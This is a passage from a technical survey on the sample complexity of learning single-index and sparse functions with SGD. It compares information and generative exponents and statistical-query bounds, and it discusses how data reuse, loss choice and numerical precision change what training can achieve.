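The generative exponent is the first k ≥ 1 for which ζ_k is not identically zero. The information exponent is the first k for which ζ_k is correlated with y itself, so it can be much larger. *Can Neural Networks Achieve Optimal Computational-statistical Tradeoff?* (2026) identifies the lack of correlation between ζ_k and y as the main reason plain SGD needs so many samples when k* is above 2.

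The difference can be infinite. If y = zξ, where ξ is independent Gaussian noise, the average label is 0 for every z, so no correlational query reveals v₀. The squared label is z² on average, so the generative exponent is 2.

For polynomial link functions, the generative exponent is 2 if the polynomial is even and 1 otherwise, regardless of its degree. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) credits Chen and Meka with an earlier algorithm that learns polynomial link functions from about d samples by transforming the labels. For some other link functions, such as z²e^(−z²), no transformation lowers the exponent, and both exponents are 4. Damian and colleagues constructed smooth link functions for every possible generative exponent.

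The table omits logarithmic factors from the rates. *A Noise Sensitivity Exponent Controls Large Statistical-to-Computational Gaps* (2026) gives the same two query bounds side by side. General queries may use any function of x and y.

| Link function | Information exponent | Generative exponent | Online SGD | Correlational query bound | General query bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| z² | 2 | 2 | d | d | d |
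| z³ − 3z | 3 | 1 | d² | d^(3/2) | d |
| z⁴ − 6z² + 3 | 4 | 2 | d³ | d² | d |
| z²e^(−z²) | 4 | 4 | d³ | d² | d² |

For z⁴ − 6z² + 3 and d = 1000, the three sample sizes are a billion, a million and a thousand.

Damian and colleagues reach the rates in the last column with an algorithm that transforms the labels with a bounded version of ζ_k, computes a partial trace, and finishes with power iteration when k ≥ 3. Low-degree polynomials also fail below these rates, so the general query bound and the low-degree method agree here. *Can Neural Networks Achieve Optimal Computational-statistical Tradeoff?* shows that a two-layer network can match the rate for every generative exponent, up to logarithmic factors, if its training combines label transformation with smoothing.

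Damian, Lee and Bruna (2025), in *The Generative Leap*, extended the theory to labels that depend on several hidden directions. The required number of samples is again d^(k/2), or d if that is larger, where the exponent k now accounts for how an algorithm can find the directions one after another.

### Using the same batch twice

SGD can do something similar to transforming the labels by hand if it takes two steps on the same data.

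Suppose one step with step size η on the sample (x, y) changes w to

w′ = w + η·y·σ′(⟨w, x⟩)·x.

If the second step uses the same sample, the neuron receives the input

⟨w′, x⟩ = ⟨w, x⟩ + η·y·σ′(⟨w, x⟩)·‖x‖².

Since ‖x‖² is about d, a step size of about 1/d shifts this input by an amount comparable to y. The second gradient then contains y·σ′(⟨w′, x⟩), which is a non-linear function of the label. If the second step used a fresh sample, the shift would contain no information about the new label.

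Dandi and colleagues showed in 2024 that two steps of full-batch gradient descent on the squared loss can already go beyond correlational queries. In the same year, *Neural network learns low-dimensional polynomials with SGD near the information-theoretic limit* used repeated batches to train a two-layer network on polynomial link functions with close to d samples. For the link function z³ − 3z and d = 1000, this takes on the order of thousands of samples instead of the million that online SGD needs.

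The step size matters as much as reusing data. If η is far below 1/d in this calculation, the second gradient is almost the same as the first, and the non-linear effect is negligible. *From Information to Generative Exponent* (2025) notes that the best known guarantees for full-batch gradient flow on the squared loss still depend on the information exponent, even though gradient flow, the limit of infinitely small steps, reuses all its data. The paper concludes that the learning rate helps determine which class of queries SGD can simulate.

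The information exponent therefore still describes a common form of training. *Learning single-index models via harmonic decomposition* (2025) notes that it remains relevant for online SGD on the squared or cross-entropy loss, although other algorithms can do much better.

### Gradient queries and the choice of loss

Changing the loss can have the same effect as transforming the labels. *On the Complexity of Learning Sparse Functions with Statistical and Gradient Queries* (Joshi, Misiakiewicz and Srebro, 2024) introduces a class of queries that return the derivative of a chosen loss with respect to a parameter of any differentiable model. The paper applies these queries to functions that depend on only a few of d input coordinates.

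One of their examples has inputs of ±1 and four hidden coordinates. The label is the sum of the four possible products of three hidden coordinates. The label is uncorrelated with any single coordinate or pair, so an algorithm restricted to correlational queries has to find three coordinates at once, which takes about d³ queries. However, the label equals 4 only when all four hidden coordinates are 1. A query that tests whether the label is 4 is therefore correlated with each hidden coordinate, and about d queries are enough.

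The absolute loss |u − y| can produce such a query, but the squared loss cannot. The derivative of the absolute loss with respect to the prediction u is 1 if u is above the label y and −1 if it is below, so a prediction of 3 separates the label 4 from the rest. Joshi and colleagues proved that, for these sparse functions, gradients of the squared loss are exactly as powerful as correlational queries, while gradients of the absolute loss are as powerful as general statistical queries.

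They also trained two-layer networks with online SGD on a version of this function with random coefficients, for d = 100, 300 and 500. With the squared loss, the number of steps needed to escape the initial plateau grew faster than d. With the absolute loss, the networks learned the function in a number of steps proportional to d. No sample appeared twice in these runs, so the improvement came only from changing the loss.

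Gradient queries are still an imperfect model of SGD. An algorithm that uses them can request a gradient at any point of any model, which SGD cannot do. But the lower bounds assume worst-case errors, which Joshi and colleagues describe as much more pessimistic than sampling noise. They expect that the query model correctly predicts how SGD behaves on ordinary networks in many cases, and their experiments support this for the loss function.

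### Batch size and numerical precision

Abbe and colleagues proved that SGD on a suitable network can also exceed the limits of general statistical query algorithms when the batches are small enough given the gradients' rounding error ρ.

The proof relies on a way to recover a single example from batch averages. Suppose each example is a string of bits and a batch contains 100 examples. The fraction of examples whose first bit is 1 is a multiple of 0.01. If the reported average is accurate to within less than 0.005, rounding it to the nearest multiple gives the exact count. The algorithm chooses the first bit at random according to these counts, draws a new batch, and counts the examples that begin with that bit. It keeps adding bits until only one example in the batch matches all of them, then reads the rest of that example from the averages.

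Each additional bit of precision doubles the largest batch size for which the method works. The method also needs several averages over the same batch. A gradient provides these because it has many coordinates, but Ke Yang's honest oracle does not, and learning from that oracle is provably weaker than learning from samples.

With large batches and coarse rounding, SGD can do no more than a statistical query algorithm. This is harder to prove for full-batch training, because each step depends on the same data as all earlier steps. The theorem requires the number of examples to exceed about

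T·p·log(1/ρ)/ρ²

for T steps and p parameters. With a thousand steps, a million parameters and ρ = 0.001, this is nearly 10¹⁶ examples, ignoring constants. The corresponding condition for fresh mini-batches depends only on the logarithm of T·p and requires tens of millions of examples per batch.

Barzilai and Shamir's lower bound doesn't apply to the artificial networks that extract examples, because the gradients of some neurons vanish during training and violate the condition on rare samples. Whether more ordinary networks can also violate it is an open question.

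### How to check a claim that training is hard

When a paper infers from a statistical query bound that training is hard, the first thing to check is which errors the bound allows, because a theorem about worst-case errors may not hold for random ones. For the target sin(⟨u, x⟩), where u has length √d, earlier work proved that gradient methods fail under small adversarial errors. Barzilai and Shamir showed that standard SGD on two-layer networks also fails, even after a number of steps exponential in d^(1/3). The statistical query prediction was right here, but confirming it took a separate proof. If a paper obtains its sample size by setting the query tolerance τ to 1/√n, the result is a heuristic estimate that can be too high or too low.

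Many lower bounds for SGD assume that every step uses a fresh sample, but practitioners usually pass over the same data many times. Joshi and colleagues expect general statistical queries to still cover training with repeated passes on ordinary networks, though nobody has proved this in general. If they are right, the generative exponent is a safer guide than the information exponent when a training run reuses its data.

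Whether the bound applies to training also depends on whether it covers all queries or only correlational ones, and on which loss the network uses. A correlational bound does not rule out fast training with the absolute loss. The distinction between correlational and general queries disappears when labels take only two values, because every function of such a label is a constant plus a multiple of the label. Transforming the labels therefore can't help, so a correlational bound is better evidence of hardness for two-class problems than for regression.

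Finally, a bound may not fit how the network represents its functions. Barzilai and Shamir consider inputs of d random signs where the label is one unknown coordinate. With d = 1000 and 20 samples, the chance that any other coordinate agrees with the label on all 20 samples is about one in a thousand. SGD on a suitable sparsely connected two-layer network finds the coordinate from about log d samples. But a query model that bounds only the length of the error in a vector of averages predicts that the sample size must grow like a power of d.

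That prediction is more accurate for networks that treat all directions of the input alike. Joshi and colleagues explain that such a network effectively has to search over rotated coordinate axes as well, and that it needs at least about d samples.
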